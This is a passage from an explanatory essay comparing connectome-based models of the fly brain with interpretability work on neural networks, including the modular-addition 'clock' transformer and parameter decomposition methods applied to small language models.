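Even so, wiring can predict a lot once researchers fill in the missing values. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They used the connectome to set which of the model's roughly 45,000 neurons were connected and by how many synapses. Other studies showed whether the connections were excitatory or inhibitory.

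That left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each connected pair of types. The team used gradient descent, without any recordings of neural activity, to set these numbers so that the network could detect motion in films. The model's responses still agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, it correctly predicted which cells respond to the direction of motion.

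The researchers had to assume that all cells of one type share the same properties and that the circuit's function is to detect motion. The second assumption is safe in this part of the fly's brain, but for most brain regions nobody can specify the task so precisely. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, and the versions reached different solutions. Those that detected motion best generally gave better predictions.

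Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled almost the whole fly brain without training it on a task. Each of more than 125,000 cells had a voltage $V_i$ that followed

$$\tau\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i$$

and fired when the voltage reached a threshold. A spike in cell $j$ changed the input $I_i$ by $\pm w\,n_{ij}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ and the sign came from the predicted transmitter. The strength $w$ was the same for every synapse. The researchers adjusted this single number until sugar signals produced a plausible response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

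With its sugar-sensing cells activated, the fly brain model predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on living flies largely confirmed these predictions, and the model also worked for a grooming circuit. But its cells were silent without input, had identical electrical properties and were unaffected by neuromodulators. It therefore works best for short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle and is of little use for studying hunger, sleep or learning.

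Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the general problem with pairs of simulated networks. The two networks in each pair had the same connections but different neuron properties, and one was trained to imitate the other. The shared wiring often did little to make their activity match in neurons the training had not covered. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons usually fixed the mismatch. This suggests that a connectome is much more useful when combined with some recordings of activity.

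### Reading a memory from a map

No one appears to have read a specific memory from a static connectome. Uytiepo and colleagues found extra connections in mice that had learned to fear a box, but they had tagged the active cells and already knew what the mice had learned. In a real test, researchers would have to work out from the map alone, for example, which of two odours the animal had learned to avoid.

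Someone with the weights of a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, can recover stored patterns without any record of the training by starting the network from many random states and collecting the patterns it settles into. But this doesn't show that one pattern stands for Paris and another for Rome, because nothing in the weights labels the units.

A language model's inputs and outputs are words, which serve as such labels. In a brain, researchers would have to work inwards from the sense organs and back from the muscles. A map of the whole fly brain makes this possible in principle, but a cubic millimetre of cortex includes neither end of the path from senses to muscles. Researchers would also need to separate what the animal learned from the wiring it was born with and from chance differences between individuals, perhaps by comparing many maps of trained and untrained animals.

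Neuroscientists disagree about whether structure alone would ever be enough. The median respondent in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not expect a working emulation of even the worm's nervous system until around 2045.

### A network that adds on a clock

In an artificial network none of these values is missing, and researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation of one small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. It subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, much as a clock subtracts 12, so 60 plus 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, and after much more training it could also answer the rest.

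The trained network works in three steps:

1. It converts each number into positions on several circles. For a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network used mainly five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of their sum, using the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
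$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$
3. The output layer compares this position with that of every possible answer $c$, and gives $c$ a score of roughly
$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$
where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency.

For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. A single frequency would barely separate it from some wrong answers. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. But wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at others. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next-highest answer only 2.6.

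Nanda and colleagues found the circles in the network's weights and the sums in its activations. The formula accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Removing one of the five frequencies made the answers worse, but removing the rest of the signal did not. The second step is the least exact because a weighted sum can't multiply two inputs, so the network approximates the products with its attention weights and nonlinear neurons.

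This counts as an explanation because it replaces more than 200,000 parameters with a few lines of trigonometry and predicts the effect of damaging a particular part. But it may not apply to other networks, even ones that do the same sum. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that a modest change in a network's design could lead it to use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm to distinguish it from this one, the clock.

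### Why larger networks are harder

Nanda's team knew exactly what their network had to compute, and mathematicians had understood such sums for centuries. A language model does an unknown number of tasks, many of which have no precise description. It also has billions of parameters, and because of superposition one weight may take part in many unrelated computations.

Because of the symmetries described earlier, many different parameter files also produce exactly the same behaviour. One of these symmetries is that the neurons in an MLP layer can be reordered, and for a layer with 3,072 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. No single weight in such a file has a fixed meaning, because its value depends partly on which of the equivalent versions training produced.

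A network with two weights that computes $y = uvx$ gives $y = 6x$ with $u = 2, v = 3$ and also with $u = 1, v = 6$. Of all the settings that give $y = 6x$, only $u = v = \sqrt6$ and $u = v = -\sqrt6$ have the smallest penalty on $u^2 + v^2$. Whittington and Dorrell report a similar result for larger linear networks. With a penalty on large weights, what a network does determines its weights, but without one, two networks can have similar weights and do different things, or do the same thing with very different weights.

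They also describe a task, sorting four points into two classes, that networks can solve in two ways. The first two coordinates determine the class only in combination, while the third determines it alone, with a large or small gap between the classes. If the gap is large, a network learns to read the third coordinate with two neurons, and if it is small, the network uses one neuron for each point. Someone who saw only that both networks sort the points correctly couldn't tell which method each one used.

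In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Versions with very different synapses and ion channels could produce almost the same rhythm. So even perfect measurements of one animal's synapses would not show which values matter.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Single weights may be the wrong units for understanding a network. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better ones by splitting the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input.

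The memory of capitals for France and Italy illustrates the idea. Its weights were

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This table can be split by rows, but both rows are needed to answer for either country. It can also be split into the two outer products it was built from, one for France and one for Italy. Either one can then be removed without affecting the answer for the other country. Parameter decomposition is designed to find this second split without information about how the table was made.

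*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which trains a set of components with three loss terms. The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second makes the few components that seem most important for an input reproduce the network's output. The third favours simple components, which involve few directions and few layers.

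The researchers tested the method on small networks whose workings they thought they knew, including one that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. It found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. But it required a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only if the researchers correctly guessed how many components an input should need.

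The follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, builds each weight matrix from single outer products, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \quad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A small trained network estimates $g_c$, the importance of subcomponent $c$ for the current input. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent cannot be reduced, and 0 means it can be reduced by any amount. During training, the program picks each multiplier $m_c$ at random from the allowed range. Two of the four loss terms penalize differences between the output of the altered weights $W'$ and the original output, one with all layers altered and one with a single layer altered at a time. The other two keep the sum of the subcomponents close to $W$ and push the importances towards zero.

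On the toy model of superposition, this method recovered the feature directions almost perfectly. On the network with 100 functions, it contradicted an earlier result. The first method had split the output weights into about 100 parts, one for each function. With the new method, the researchers found that these weights worked as one large part, and they attributed the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. Their explanation is plausible, but the disagreement shows how much a decomposition can depend on the method, even when the network is tiny and the task is known.

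*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 small, where it located some interpretable subcomponents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert words to and from vectors. Their version keeps three loss terms (the random test, the penalty on importance and the term for the sum) and adds two. One penalizes subcomponents that are important for many inputs. The other trains the decomposition to withstand the removal of the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that a search can find.

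This last term is meant to rule out decompositions that reproduce all the network's outputs without explaining how it works. For example, a decomposition could contain a separate set of weights for every training example, each giving the right output on that example, plus one more part that makes everything sum to the original weights. Such a decomposition fails if the unused parts may be present in any combination, because they would interfere with one another.

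About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. Subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which may help explain why single heads are hard to interpret. The researchers traced how the model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v >" and drew a simplified graph with 14 subcomponents. Removing two of them reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model tended to predict other closing symbols instead.

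The decomposition is less complete than these examples suggest. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. With only the important subcomponents, it was 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training. In the worst-case test, the difference between the altered and original predictions, on a measure that is zero when they agree, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible attack, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

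The method relies on different parts of the model being needed at different times. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Interpreting language model parameters* points out that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. General processes such as tracking grammar might be used on every token.

### Prediction and control without explanation

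Running a model gives its exact output, but only for the prompts someone tries. The vocabulary of the 67-million-parameter model allows about $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ prompts of four tokens. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 200,000 years. The modular-addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a complete table of its behaviour is easy to make. The trigonometric account still adds to that table, because the table doesn't show what would happen if someone removed one of the frequencies.

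Researchers can also change a model without knowing how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was important at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them as ":o". The edit worked but had some effect on other text. An adapter trained by gradient descent on 947 examples made the same change with less damage elsewhere than the manual edit, without anyone having to understand the weights. An adapter trained on ten examples did less damage than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text, so understanding may be more useful when there are few examples to train on. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, and most other edits would probably be harder to make by hand.

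Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied transformers in which most weights are zero. A language model described the inputs on which removing a given weight changed the predictions, and the researchers tested each description on new text. Between 12 and 31 per cent of the weights had a short description that passed, a larger share than in ordinary transformers. This is encouraging for methods that examine one weight at a time, but most weights had no description that passed, and a list with a sentence for every weight would be longer than the parameter file.
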